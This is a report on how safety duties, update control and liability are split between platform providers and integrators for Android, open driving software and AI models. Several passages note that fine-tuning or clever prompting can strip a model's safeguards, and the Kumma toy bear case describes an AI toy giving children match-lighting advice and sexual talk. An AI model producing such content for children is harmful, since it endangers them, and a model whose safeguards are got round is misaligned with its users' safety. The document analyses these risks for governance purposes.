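# How Safety Responsibility Is Divided Between Open Platform Providers and the Firms That Build on Them

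## Who supplies what: platforms, integrators and the three things they divide

Many products rely on software that a different firm wrote. A Samsung phone runs Google's Android operating system. A driverless shuttle may run on driving software that its builder downloaded for free, and a hospital's dictation assistant may send every sentence to a language model in another company's data centre. The firm or foundation that supplies the software or model is the platform provider. The firm that builds it into its own product or service and offers that to others is the integrator. An open platform is one that outside firms may build on, whether they download it or only access it over a network.

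Platform providers and integrators divide three things: safety obligations, update control and liability. A safety obligation is a duty, set by law, a technical standard or a contract, to do something that makes the product safer, such as testing it or warning its users. Update control is the practical power to change, patch or withdraw the software after customers have it. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. A firm can have one of these without another, although people often call all three "responsibility". For example, it can have a duty to fix a flaw but no way to reach the devices that contain it.

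FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, sold a teddy bear called Kumma whose conversation came from GPT-4o, a model that ran on OpenAI's computers. In November 2025 PIRG, an American consumer group, reported that the bear explained how to find and light matches and, when researchers prompted it, talked in depth about sex. NPR (2025) reported that OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for breaking its usage policies. FoloToy announced a halt to sales and a safety audit. The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills* described the bear as still listed at $99 but sold out. AFP, however, found it on sale at that price, now running on a chatbot from Coze, a platform of the Chinese firm ByteDance.

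OpenAI's contract obliged FoloToy not to use the service in ways that endanger anyone under 18. Each firm had some control over updates. OpenAI could withdraw its model from FoloToy's products but could not take the bear off the market, and FoloToy could put another company's model inside. If a child had been burned, product liability law, rather than the contract or control over updates, would have determined who paid. The family's claim might have named the toymaker, the model's supplier or both.

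### Three kinds of openness

What a provider can still do after release depends largely on the form in which it lets others have the platform.

Some providers publish source code, the human-readable text of a program. Baidu, the Chinese search company, did this in 2017 with Apollo, its software for self-driving cars. Lei Ma, a product manager at Baidu, told TechNode that anyone could take Apollo, modify it or not, put it on a car and sell the car anywhere in the world, and that Baidu would claim no revenue, data or intellectual property. A provider on those terms doesn't know what happens to a downloaded copy unless the integrator reports back. It can publish a corrected version, but each integrator decides whether to install it. *Autonomous car platform Apollo doesn't want you to reinvent the wheel* notes that Apollo carries the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence grants its copyright permissions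 irrevocably, so Baidu cannot recall old copies.

AI developers can also publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own machines and fine-tune it, or train it further on new data to change its behaviour. An engineer can read source code to find out why a program misbehaves, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that are much harder to interpret, so an integrator can alter the model without learning much about why it behaves as it does. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of an April 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub, warns that downstream developers can fine-tune away the original safeguards. Many of these models also run on fairly cheap hardware, where nobody may be monitoring them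 directly. The provider can release a better version and close its own download page, but copies already in circulation keep working.

A hosted model stays on the provider's computers, and integrators send it requests and receive answers through an application programming interface, or API. The provider can log the requests, change the model for every customer at once, and cut a customer off. OpenAI claimed this power in its statement about Kumma, quoted in 80 Level's *AI Powered Teddy Bear Found Telling Children About Fetishes*: the rules apply to every developer using the API, and "we monitor and enforce them". Yet the suspension followed an outside group's tests. A provider may have access to all the traffic and still not notice that a customer is using its model in a toy. Partnership on AI adds that integrators can get round a hosted model's safeguards too, by prompting it cleverly or,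 where the provider allows it, by fine-tuning.

These forms mix in practice. The code of openpilot, a driver-assistance program from the American company comma.ai, is open to all, but comma.ai also sends updates over the air to the devices it sells, and by default those devices upload driving data to its servers. It can therefore see and change far more than Baidu could with a downloaded copy of Apollo. With AI models, a company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model for paying customers can monitor its use about as well as an application developer could, while the model's maker cannot. The provider's reach after release depends much more on who runs the computers than on the licence, which sets out what an integrator may do.

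### Phones, vehicles and AI models

Android is the most settled of these arrangements. Google leads the system's development and publishes its core as source code. Chip makers such as Qualcomm and MediaTek supply the processor and the low-level software that lets Android run on it. Phone makers such as Samsung and Xiaomi combine these, add features and apps, and sell the phones under their own names. They must follow Google's compatibility rules if they want its app store on the phone. Network operators sell many of the handsets, and some test updates before subscribers receive them. Google also sells its Pixel phones, so it is an integrator of its own platform and a competitor of the firms it supplies.

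Baidu set out to repeat this with cars. Apollo had more than 50 partners when Baidu released the first version in July 2017, including the carmakers Chery and FAW and the parts suppliers Bosch and Continental. In the company's announcement, chief operating officer Qi Lu called Apollo in essence the "Android" of the autonomous driving industry (Baidu, 2017). By January 2018 it had 90 partners. Apollo appealed to them because it saved time. An engineer at AutonomouStuff, an American supplier, installed and tuned the software on a Lincoln in three days. TechNode reported that this would normally have taken a dozen people six months.

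Autovista24's *Baidu attracts top partners for its ‘Android for cars’ driverless project* (2017) described the bargain differently, as software in return for data, on Google's model. That is hard to reconcile with Ma's assurance that Baidu claimed no data. This matters for safety because a provider that collects no data can't learn how its software behaves in other firms' cars. In its announcement, Baidu also predicted fully autonomous driving on city streets and highways by the end of 2020. The business that has developed since then looks less like Android, as Baidu now owns Apollo Go, the largest robotaxi operator in China according to *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). The same article reports that Chinese robotaxi firms expanding abroad mostly supply the driving technology and leave much of the cost of owning and running fleets to carmakers,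 ride-hailing platforms and local operators.

Autoware, the other large open driving project, belongs to no single company. ASAM's *Members Profile* describes the Autoware Foundation as a non-profit, founded in 2018, that hosts the software and brings its developers together. The code covers the whole driving task, from perceiving the surroundings to controlling the vehicle. The Foundation reports figures of 500 companies, 30 types of vehicle and 20 countries, though these may be a couple of years old. Version 2.0 came out on 2 November 2026, according to the Foundation's *Newsroom*. A vehicle that runs Autoware can depend on a long chain of suppliers. S&P Global reports that Tier IV, a company that develops Autoware, is building Nvidia's AI models into it and has a bus project with Nvidia and the truck maker Isuzu. If such a bus brakes too late, the cause could lie in Nvidia's model, in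 Autoware, in Tier IV's integration of the two or in Isuzu's brakes.

With openpilot, a private car owner does the integrator's job, and the carmaker, which designed the car for different software, may have no part in the decision to install it. The owner buys a device and a wiring harness from comma.ai and connects them to the car's internal network. Over that network, openpilot sends the same electronic steering, gas and brake commands that the factory's assistance features use. According to comma.ai's *What is openpilot?*, it replaces the factory's lane centring and, on some cars, its adaptive cruise control, but leaves automatic emergency braking in place. The company listed more than 325 supported vehicles in February 2026 (*openpilot supports 325+ vehicles*).

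In AI, the platform is usually a foundation model, which is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train these models, and fine-tuners adapt them to a field or a language. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face store models for download, and some also run them for customers. Application firms turn a model into a product by adding an interface and a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's words. Finally, an organization such as a bank or a school buys the application and provides it to staff or the public. Partnership on AI uses the example of sexual images made of people without their consent to show how prevention is divided along this chain. The model developer can screen its training data, and the fine-tuner can add content filters. The hosting site can enforce rules against models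 built to make such images, and the application firm can detect the images and let users report them. Prevention will be incomplete if any of them relies on the others to do it.

### What each firm knows

It is difficult to give each duty to the firm best placed to carry it out, because the necessary knowledge is split between firms. A provider knows how it built the component and what tests it ran, but a general-purpose model may end up in a toy, a tax adviser or a triage line, and nobody can test for every use. The integrator knows the use and the users but usually cannot look inside the component. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, observed that companies dealing directly with customers, some of them small businesses, may lack the power, access or capability to address every risk. They need information from firms further up the supply chain and a way to report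 problems to whoever can fix them.

Brown illustrates the gap with a developer that sells hospitals a tool for checking lung X-rays for signs of cancer. The developer buys a voice recognition model so that doctors can dictate comments into the patient's report. Suppose the model handles some accents badly. Its maker might know the error rates but not that the model is used for cancer reports. The hospital, which might never have heard of the maker, would know how a misheard word could harm a patient. The developer has a contract with both, so a warning about the errors reaches the hospital only if the developer asks for it, understands it and passes it on.

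Contracts limit what most firms can see of their supply chains. *Position is Power* (2025), a paper on system prompts, points out that every organisation in a chain can add a prompt that alters the model's behaviour a good deal, but each sees only what it added itself. The paper uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm cannot see its own supply chain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) goes further, describing many firms in AI supply chains as dependent on several others at once, often anonymous ones; a conventional parts buyer can at least name its suppliers.

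Fuller disclosure would only partly solve this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) separates three reasons why a warning may never reach the firm that uses an AI system. A supplier may withhold what it knows, probably for commercial reasons; it may not realise that it has created a risk; or the risk may arise only when several firms' technologies interact, and so first appear in use. A duty to disclose addresses deliberate withholding but does little about interactions, since no firm has anything to disclose until somebody tests the finished combination. The paper sensibly proposes allocating responsibility by each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, but these criteria can assign responsibility to different firms. With Kumma, for example, FoloToy knew that its users were children, while OpenAI controlled the model that talked to them.

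A company that trains the model, runs it and sells the finished application avoids most of these handovers. Partnership on AI acknowledges that this can simplify accountability while concentrating control and leaving outsiders with less to inspect.

### How large and how concentrated the AI chain is

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to build the first broad map of who supplies whom in AI. The researchers searched Google month by month for news of 36 model providers' deals and partnerships since November 2022, then had a language model extract every relationship described in the results. More than 13,000 documents yielded about 9,700 organisations. After dropping those that barely appeared, the researchers had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. A link can be a supply of goods or services, an investment, a partnership or one of several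 other kinds of tie. The researchers checked 50 extracted relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full. Of the other five, four had sources they could no longer check and one had a wrong status.

Google had the most established ties (1,345), ahead of Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting only cases where one organisation supplies another, OpenAI had 311 direct ties, and 852 organisations were within two steps downstream of it. A provider loses track of its users at the second step. In one entry, ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, so its immediate supplier is Microsoft.

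Cen and colleagues measured concentration by calculating each company's share of the established ties between companies. The best-connected tenth held 80% of the total, and about 85% in the part of the network that concerns AI models. They also computed the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares (HHI = Σ sᵢ²). Its reciprocal is the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same index. For AI models, that number was about 28, in a network of 1,204.

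The figures count relationships, not money, and the authors expect that shares of revenue would look even more concentrated. However, the search began with the names of 36 model providers, so some of the concentration around them comes from the method. The data also omit private deals and most of the small firms that build on a model without issuing a press release, so the true number of integrators must be far larger.

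Even so, the broad pattern is believable, and it affects bargaining. A provider with thousands of integrators cannot study each one's product, and a small integrator can seldom negotiate the provider's terms. Hopkins and colleagues add that a firm which has built its application around one model's peculiarities may find it costly to move to another. FoloToy's switch to Coze suggests that the cost can be low for a simple product, at least if no one checks how well the new model has been tested with children.

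The same few positions recur in all three industries, with different firms in them:

| Industry | Who writes the code or trains the model | Who can push an update | Who faces the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones: Android | Google, with low-level software from chip makers and additions from phone makers | The phone maker for the whole system; Google for its own apps and some system parts | The phone maker and often a network operator |
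| Vehicles: Apollo | Baidu and its partners | Baidu for its own fleet; the integrator for a downloaded copy | Apollo Go, or the carmaker or fleet operator |
| Vehicles: Autoware | Member companies and other contributors | The firm that builds or runs the vehicle | The vehicle maker or transport operator |
| Vehicles: openpilot | comma.ai and outside contributors | comma.ai, once the owner restarts the device | comma.ai for the device; the carmaker for the car |
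| AI: hosted model | The model developer | The model developer for the model; the application firm for its prompts and software | The application firm or the organisation that bought the application |
| AI: open-weight model | The model developer, then any fine-tuners | Whoever runs the copy | The application firm or the organisation that bought the application |

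## Passing safety assumptions from the component maker to the integrator

The car industry has a procedure for selling a part to firms whose vehicles the seller has never seen. A chip maker may finish a microcontroller years before the cars that will use it, and the same chip may end up in a seat heater or a brake. Since the chip maker can't test the chip in those cars, it assumes a use, shows that the chip is safe for that use, and lists what must be true of the vehicle for the result to hold. Each integrator then checks its own vehicle against the list.

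The procedure comes from ISO 26262, the industry's main standard for functional safety, which deals with hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the driving situation occurs and how well the people involved could avoid the harm. The grades, called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), run from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and testing. The standard is not an EU or UN regulation, but ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical industry's association, treats compliance as necessary, partly because most supply contracts require it.

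### Proving a part safe before anyone knows its use

ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context", where the context is the vehicle. Normally a development team defines a vehicle function, analyses its hazards and sets safety goals, and the requirements for each part follow from those goals. A supplier working out of context has no vehicle to analyse. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues explain in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* that the supplier therefore assumes the safety requirements a vehicle would place on the part, along with the design of everything around it. The supplier then works much as usual, deriving detailed hardware and software requirements, building and testing the part, and assembling evidence that it meets the requirements up to a stated ASIL.

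That evidence is valid only under certain conditions, called the assumptions of use. The supplier lists them in a safety manual, along with the safety requirements it assumed and instructions for installing the part.

ZVEI's example of a steering column lock shows how such a condition arises. The lock must engage only when the car is standing still, and its software receives the car's speed from another control unit over the internal network. When the engineers analyze how each piece of software could fail, they find that the steering locks if the speed reads zero while the car is moving. They add a check that rejects corrupted or missing messages, but they cannot verify from inside the lock that the other unit measured the speed correctly. So they require the designers of the whole system to ensure that the speed signal itself meets ASIL D. If a supplier sold the lock software separately,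 this requirement would go into the safety manual.

The integrator first derives safety requirements from its own vehicle and checks that the supplier's assumed requirements match them. It then checks every assumption of use. If something doesn't match, the part is unsuitable or the integrator must add a safety measure. The integrator must also meet any safety requirement that the part doesn't cover and justify any departure from the manual. ZVEI warns that people planning to use a ready-made part easily overlook this work.

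Microchip, an American chip maker, explains in one of its manuals what an integrator can do about an unmet assumption. The integrator can show that another solution works about as well, or that the issue is irrelevant because, for example, the vehicle doesn't use that module of the chip. If it can't show either, it must estimate how much the deviation raises the failure rate and weakens the detection of faults. Otherwise Microchip's failure analysis is not valid for that vehicle, and the chip has not been shown to be safe there, although it may be.

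Šljivo and colleagues formalize this logic by describing a part with contracts of the form C = ⟨A, G⟩, where A stands for assumptions about the part's surroundings and G for what the part guarantees if they hold. If A is false, the contract guarantees nothing. Some contracts must hold in every setting where the part is used, while others apply only to particular settings. The researchers tried the method on a controller that moves a lifting arm to a preset position. They developed the controller once and reused it in two construction machines. They considered the method necessary because ISO 26262, then in its first edition, specified what information firms should exchange but gave no guidance on systematically capturing and validating the assumptions.

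Even a careful integrator can check only the assumptions somebody wrote down. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, which accelerated more slowly, and a value for horizontal speed grew too large for the variable that stored it. The calculation that failed had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Under ISO 26262, integrators should deal with surplus functions for this sort of reason, and can do so by reliably deactivating them.

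### Agreeing on who does what

A carmaker that orders a part from a known supplier can divide the work directly by signing a development interface agreement with the supplier. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) defines this as an agreement on each party's activities and on the evidence and documents they will review or exchange. A separate supply agreement covers production. According to a training document from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, the development interface agreement also names a safety manager on each side and sets the safety targets, including automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs).

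Frese, Hatebur and colleagues (2018), in *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management*, describe how Ford uses a development interface agreement to coordinate safety work with its suppliers. Their example is a driver-assistance system in which a camera and a radar feed a computer that commands the brakes and the engine. Several suppliers make these units, each on its own schedule. A supplier can't finish its safety requirements until Ford has set the safety goals, so a late document at one firm delays another. For every document, the agreement states who writes it, when the other side sees it, whether that side gets a copy or may only read it on site, and how closely that side will check it. Ford can compare each safety requirement it sent with the supplier's version to catch misreadings, and then spot-check the more detailed work. Frese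 and colleagues report successful pilot projects but give no figures on whether this approach caught more errors.

Such an agreement requires two firms that know each other. A company that downloads driving software from a public website, or a developer who downloads a language model, has nobody to sign with. Whatever the provider publishes has to serve as both the manual and the agreement.

### Hazards without a malfunction

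ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, but a camera system can work exactly as designed and still miss a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind, which come from gaps in the specification or limits in performance. It applies to systems that must interpret their surroundings, from simple driver assistance to full automation. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate abuse or cyberattacks. This makes a supplier's list of assumptions much longer, because the manual for a perception system has to describe roads, light and weather as well as the voltages, temperatures and signals that would be enough for a chip.

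Machine learning adds a further difficulty, because ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can fully specify what a component should do and check the result against the specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that this assumption fails for a trained component, which learns from examples. According to the paper, a team can still state the top-level requirement, "identify pedestrians", completely enough to trace it to the hazard. The team can also add what it knows for certain, for instance by rejecting any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall, or allow the trained component to choose only among behaviours already known to be safe. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) accepts that testing of perception is generally incomplete, but suggests that the out-of-context procedure might at least help organise its development.

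A perception component's test score is weak evidence of a vehicle's safety. A component that misses one pedestrian in a hundred images might miss people in scattered single frames, which hardly matters, or miss the same person for two full seconds, which could be fatal. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) observed in *The missing link* that safety cases for self-driving vehicles state requirements for the whole system, while those for trained components cover only the component, and no argument connects the two. (ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment.) Their paper, written with engineers from the Japanese parts supplier DENSO, offers a template for the missing argument.

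ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, is the industry's own guidance on errors in the output of AI elements within a vehicle, including trained models. The final draft had chapters on deriving safety requirements, managing data sets and building the safety argument, with a section on defining the inputs the system should expect. It does not cover developing AI that runs outside the vehicle, though firms may use it as a reference for that work where no other guidance exists. ISO has already marked this document and ISO 21448 for revision.

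### A perception module in the wrong vehicle

Suppose a supplier sells a module that detects pedestrians. In the manual, the supplier assumes that the vehicle will have a top speed of 50 km/h, a laser scanner on the roof and a camera behind the windscreen, and that it will drive in nothing worse than light rain. Under those conditions, the supplier guarantees, to a stated reliability, that the module will detect a pedestrian at least 40 metres ahead. A van maker fits the same sensors in the same places and plans to drive its vans in the same weather, but at 80 km/h.

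A vehicle's stopping distance is d = vt + v²/2a, where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the van needs about 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 60 metres from 80 km/h. At the higher speed, it would hit a pedestrian even though no part had malfunctioned and the module had detected the pedestrian as the supplier guaranteed.

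The van maker could cap the speed at 50 km/h, add a longer-range sensor with its own supporting evidence, or pay the supplier to repeat its tests at 80 km/h. A cap at 64 km/h would need further tests, even though the formula shows that the van could stop within 40 metres from about that speed. The supplier measured the module's 40-metre range at speeds up to 50 km/h, and a faster van gives the module blurrier images and fewer of them before the van reaches the pedestrian.

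The other two assumptions need different checks. The van maker can confirm the sensor positions once, from the drawings, and again after repairs. Weather changes during a journey, so the van itself must detect heavy rain and slow down or stop. The manual should specify which firm has to build that rain detector and prove that it works.

*Bridging the Gap between Open Source Software and Vehicle Hardware* (Kessler, Bernhard and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case in which a Munich research institute moved Apollo to a Volkswagen Passat. The team had chosen the car's sensors for motorway driving before Apollo existed, so their layout differed from Apollo's recommended one. They rewrote parts of the perception software, built an adapter for the positioning system, and replaced Apollo's controller with their own on a separate computer. AutonomouStuff's three-day installation, by contrast,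 was on a Lincoln, the make on which Apollo tested its software.

The new controller checks incoming paths for basic consistency but not for collisions, which it relies on Apollo's planner to avoid. The integrators had to identify this assumption of use themselves. They also designed the controller to handle planner failures by keeping to the last valid path, making an emergency stop or handing over to the safety driver, who was always on board. Kessler and colleagues report that later versions of Apollo made integrating the sensors mainly a matter of configuration.

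### What Apollo and Autoware give their integrators

Baidu's *Apollo Disclaimer* says that Baidu may license the code "strictly for testing purposes" and as is, with no promise that it is accurate, complete or free of defects. It also excludes liability unless the law or a written agreement provides otherwise. These terms do not fit easily with the Baidu manager's statement that anyone could put Apollo on a car and sell it. The Apache licence does allow commercial use, but an integrator that relies on that permission has to produce all the safety evidence itself.

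Apollo does give practical instructions. The README, or introductory file, for version 6.0 calls for a vehicle with electronic steering, braking, throttle and gear selection, and says that Apollo tested the software on a Lincoln MKZ. It advises developers to start with version 1.0 on a closed track or car park, and to confirm that each part works before moving to a more capable version. It also advises anyone testing version 2.5, which drives on motorways, to ask Apollo's engineers for help before going on the road. The README notes that the open code lacks the cybersecurity defences planned for commercial products. An older overview says that Apollo itself "has certified" reference hardware as a template for partners.

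A good safety manual would contain advice like this. It would also state which safety requirements the software meets, to what level, and on what evidence, all of which the README leaves out.

Autoware comes closer to stating its assumptions. Since version 2.0, the Autoware Foundation has offered "reference designs". Each one describes a vehicle, its operating conditions and its use, and lists the exact software modules, model versions and settings. An integrator can compare its own vehicle with this description line by line. However, the designs are meant to help integrators reproduce a documented system, which does not show that the system is safe. The Autoware Foundation's *Reference Design Guideline for PoV Vehicles*, which covers privately owned cars, aims for technology readiness level 6 on the usual nine-point scale. That level means a prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment,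 which is well short of a product on sale.

The Foundation also keeps its stable code, Autoware Core, separate from newer and less settled functions, which go into Autoware Universe. According to the Autoware Foundation's *CES Community Demo #2* (2025), developers review every change to Autoware Core, and tests cover 100% of its code. Full coverage means that the tests run every part of the code, but it can't show that the code does the right thing in traffic, especially where a trained model makes the decisions. Documentation for Autoware.Auto, an earlier branch of the project, left it to the system integrator to make sure that the values in direct hardware commands suited the vehicle.

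Outside researchers have begun to supply some of the missing evidence. *Autoware Safety Analysis in cutin, cutout, and deceleration scenarios* tested how the software responds when another car cuts in, leaves the lane or brakes ahead, using scenarios from a Japanese carmakers' safety standard. The researchers believed they were the first to attempt to verify Autoware or test it automatically, though it was then about a decade old.

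According to the Autoware Foundation, the Japanese company eSOL is having eMCOS, an operating system that can run Autoware applications, certified in advance as a safety element out of context. An integrator could then have a safety manual for the operating system but none for the driving software that runs on it. Commercial suppliers could fill that gap. The Apache licence, which also covers Arm's *Autoware Safety Island*, disclaims any warranty from the original contributors but allows a firm that passes the code on to offer its own warranty and charge for it. A carmaker could buy a tested version with a safety manual from such a firm and sign a development interface agreement with it.

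### Model cards, system cards and developer guides

AI developers also write documents for the firms that build on their models. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that lists a model's intended uses, unsuitable uses, and test results broken down by group or condition. A system card, which OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their major models, is usually longer and also reports on safety tests and the safeguards around the model. Developer guides give advice based on some of this information. OpenAI's has recommended testing an application with hostile inputs before release, limiting how much users can type, and having a person review outputs in high-stakes uses. EU law now requires some of this documentation.

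Meta's model card for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, includes conditions that resemble assumptions of use. It lists eight supported languages and puts others out of scope unless the developer fine-tunes the model, adds controls and takes responsibility for safety. Meta says developers should deploy the model only as part of a system with further safeguards. It also concedes that its testing did not and could not cover every scenario, and tells developers to test the model for their own applications.

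An integrator can check conditions like these, because it knows which languages its users speak and whether it has installed a filter. But even if it meets every condition, it gets only test scores and an instruction to run more tests, which is much less than a Microchip customer gets. In the notation of Šljivo and colleagues, the card supplies part of A (the assumptions) and almost none of G (the guarantees).

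### How far the analogy holds

A language model accepts too many inputs for engineers to examine each one, but that can't be the whole explanation. The steering lock has only a handful of inputs, and engineers can ask what happens if each is too high, too low or too late. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 word fragments, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of twenty fragments. A camera can produce even more different images, yet engineers can still make a safety argument for pedestrian detection. They can do so because the task is narrow, and anyone can look at a picture and say whether there is a pedestrian in it.

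Whether a general-purpose chatbot's answer is safe may depend on who is asking. Instructions for lighting a match are harmless to an adult on a camping trip but dangerous when a teddy bear gives them to a small child. OpenAI could not have decided whether that answer was acceptable without knowing the context. But it could have told integrators which age groups its tests covered, and FoloToy would then have known how much evidence it had about safety for small children. A contract term that forbids endangering minors doesn't provide that information.

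Users also attack AI models on purpose. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, which is reasonable for cars because drivers seldom try to crash. A model provider can't exclude such actions, because people routinely try to bypass models' safeguards. They look for inputs that the tests missed, so a good average score provides limited assurance. Integrators also change the model. A chip's manual gives the permitted range for each setting, but a system prompt can contain any text, and fine-tuning can undo safeguards that the provider's evidence depended on.

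The method works better when an integrator gives a model one narrow job. In Brown's example, doctors use a voice recognition model to dictate notes on lung X-rays. The model's maker could publish error rates by accent and level of background noise, and list the microphones it assumed would be used. The firm selling the X-ray tool could compare those conditions with the hospital's staff and rooms, and require a doctor to confirm any word on which a diagnosis depends. This is much like what the van maker did. A firm that offers patients an open-ended medical chatbot built on a similar model would have no such list of conditions to check.

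Several researchers now propose full safety cases for advanced AI. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that safety cases are becoming easier to carry over from nuclear power and other hazardous industries. They also draw a distinction that helps divide the work, between dangers that come from a particular application, such as a tool that screens job candidates, and dangers that come from what the underlying model can do, whatever its intended use.

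A provider can argue about its model's abilities without knowing the final product. In 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues drafted a template for showing that a model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks. That conclusion, if true, applies to any product that uses the model as supplied. Even this argument needs assumptions about use, since an integrator may fine-tune the model or connect it to tools that make it more capable. The argument also fails once a model has the ability. The provider must then argue that its safeguards will hold, but someone may remove an open-weight model's safeguards within hours of release.

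Dangers that come from the application also require evidence from the integrator. Ibrahim Habli and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a safety case should cover the whole AI system in its setting, with the argument about a general-purpose model as one part. Salay and colleagues had asked for much the same in cars, where a further argument must connect the component's test results to the vehicle's safety. This structure seems right for products built on foundation models, but it requires providers to publish claims precise enough for integrators to use in their safety cases, and current model cards seldom contain such claims.

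Some assumptions will turn out wrong only after release. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Shalaleh Rismani and others, who found that hazard analysis methods from aviation and medical devices uncover problems in machine learning systems but need continuous monitoring to remain workable. With a downloaded model, that monitoring falls to the integrator alone.

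## Compatibility tests and licence conditions

A safety manual or model card tells an integrator what to check, but a provider that gives its software away can't enforce this advice, because an integrator that ignores it still has the software. Google found a way round this problem on phones. It gives away the operating system, but phone makers also want its app store, its other apps and the right to use the Android name, which they get only by accepting Google's conditions. Some of these conditions protect phone users, and others have mainly protected Google's search business.

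### From free code to a licensed phone

Anyone may download Android's source code, change it and sell devices that run it. Developers call an altered version a fork. The published code covers the basic functions of an operating system but leaves out the Play Store, Google Search and Google's proprietary APIs, which are ready-made functions that many apps need to work properly.

A phone maker that wants these starts with the Compatibility Definition Document, a list of requirements that Google draws up for each version of Android after consulting manufacturers. In the Android 17 edition, the Android Open Source Project, through which Google publishes the code, separates requirements from recommendations. Many of the requirements exist so that an app written for one phone will run on another. For example, a phone must have a touchscreen, a microphone and at least 4 GB of storage for apps' private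 data.

The maker then runs the Compatibility Test Suite, a free set of automated tests, on the software it intends to ship. A person has to check some other things by hand, such as whether the camera works. No set of tests can cover everything. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Compatibility Definition Document* page gives the example of graphics, where a test can confirm that the graphics functions respond correctly but not that the right picture appears on the screen. The written requirements therefore bind a maker even if its phone has passed every test.

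Up to this point the maker has tested its own device. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Compatibility program overview* presents this as a way to keep costs down, since the maker doesn't have to send the device to an outside laboratory. Google usually checks a device itself only when the maker applies for Google's apps, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Compatibility Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, and compatibility doesn't guarantee access to them. The maker must also sign a Mobile Application Distribution Agreement. Esper's *Android 12 compatibility guide* also lists a second test suite, which checks that the phone's software works with Google's apps.

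A phone maker that fails the compatibility tests, or never takes them, can still sell its phones, but it can't call them Android phones or install the Play Store, and apps that depend on Google's APIs may malfunction. Few phone makers outside China could accept that. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018) put the Play Store's share of app downloads on Android devices at more than 90%, and manufacturers told the Commission that the store was a "must-have".

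Google has the most leverage before it grants the licence. If somebody finds a compatibility problem in phones already on sale, Google typically asks the maker for corrected software. The compatibility document also requires the maker to fix an error discovered after release if the error affects other companies' apps. That requirement doesn't cover a security flaw that leaves every app working.

### Which conditions concern security

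The compatibility document's long security section requires each app to run in its own process under its own user identity, which keeps it away from other apps' files. The phone must ask users before giving an app sensitive permissions, and must encrypt their data by default once setup is finished. Whenever the phone starts, it must check each layer of software before running it, beginning from a key fixed in the hardware. If a check fails, the phone must stop unless the user chooses to continue. It must also verify a signature on every system update.

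The Android 17 edition allows software agents to carry out tasks in other apps only as the direct result of an explicit action by the user, and the phone must show which app the agent is using and for what purpose. Other protections are still only recommended, such as a separate secure processor for cryptographic keys. The Android Open Source Project expects to make this processor compulsory in a later version, which gives phone makers some warning before they must change their hardware.

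Google and the maker can test for most of these features but not for every mistake in how the maker has built them, so a phone may meet all the requirements and still contain a serious flaw.

Google put its commercial conditions in the contracts for its apps. A maker that wanted the Play Store had to pre-install Google Search and the Chrome browser. Google also paid some large manufacturers and network operators a share of its advertising revenue if they pre-installed no rival search service. Neither condition made a phone safer, but both were valuable to Google. According to the Commission, more than 95% of searches on Android devices in 2016 went through Google Search, compared with under 25% on Windows phones, where users had to install it themselves.

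The condition in Google's anti-fragmentation agreements is harder to classify. A maker that wanted Google's apps on any of its phones had to make every Android-based device it sold compatible, even devices without those apps. Google argued that this protected the whole platform.

### BADBOX 2.0 and the devices nobody certified

None of these conditions binds a manufacturer that wants only the free code. Google announced in *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) that criminals had infected more than 10 million uncertified devices running Android's open-source software. The devices formed a botnet, a network of infected devices that somebody controls remotely, and Google called it the largest known botnet of internet-connected TVs.

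Red Hot Cyber quotes HUMAN Security, which helped to uncover the botnet, as saying that the devices included tablets, set-top boxes and digital projectors. They were mostly cheap and unbranded, and factories in mainland China had made them for sale around the world. HUMAN Security counted over 1 million of them in the spring of 2025, a tenth of Google's July figure. The botnet was growing quickly, but some of the difference may come from how each company counted.

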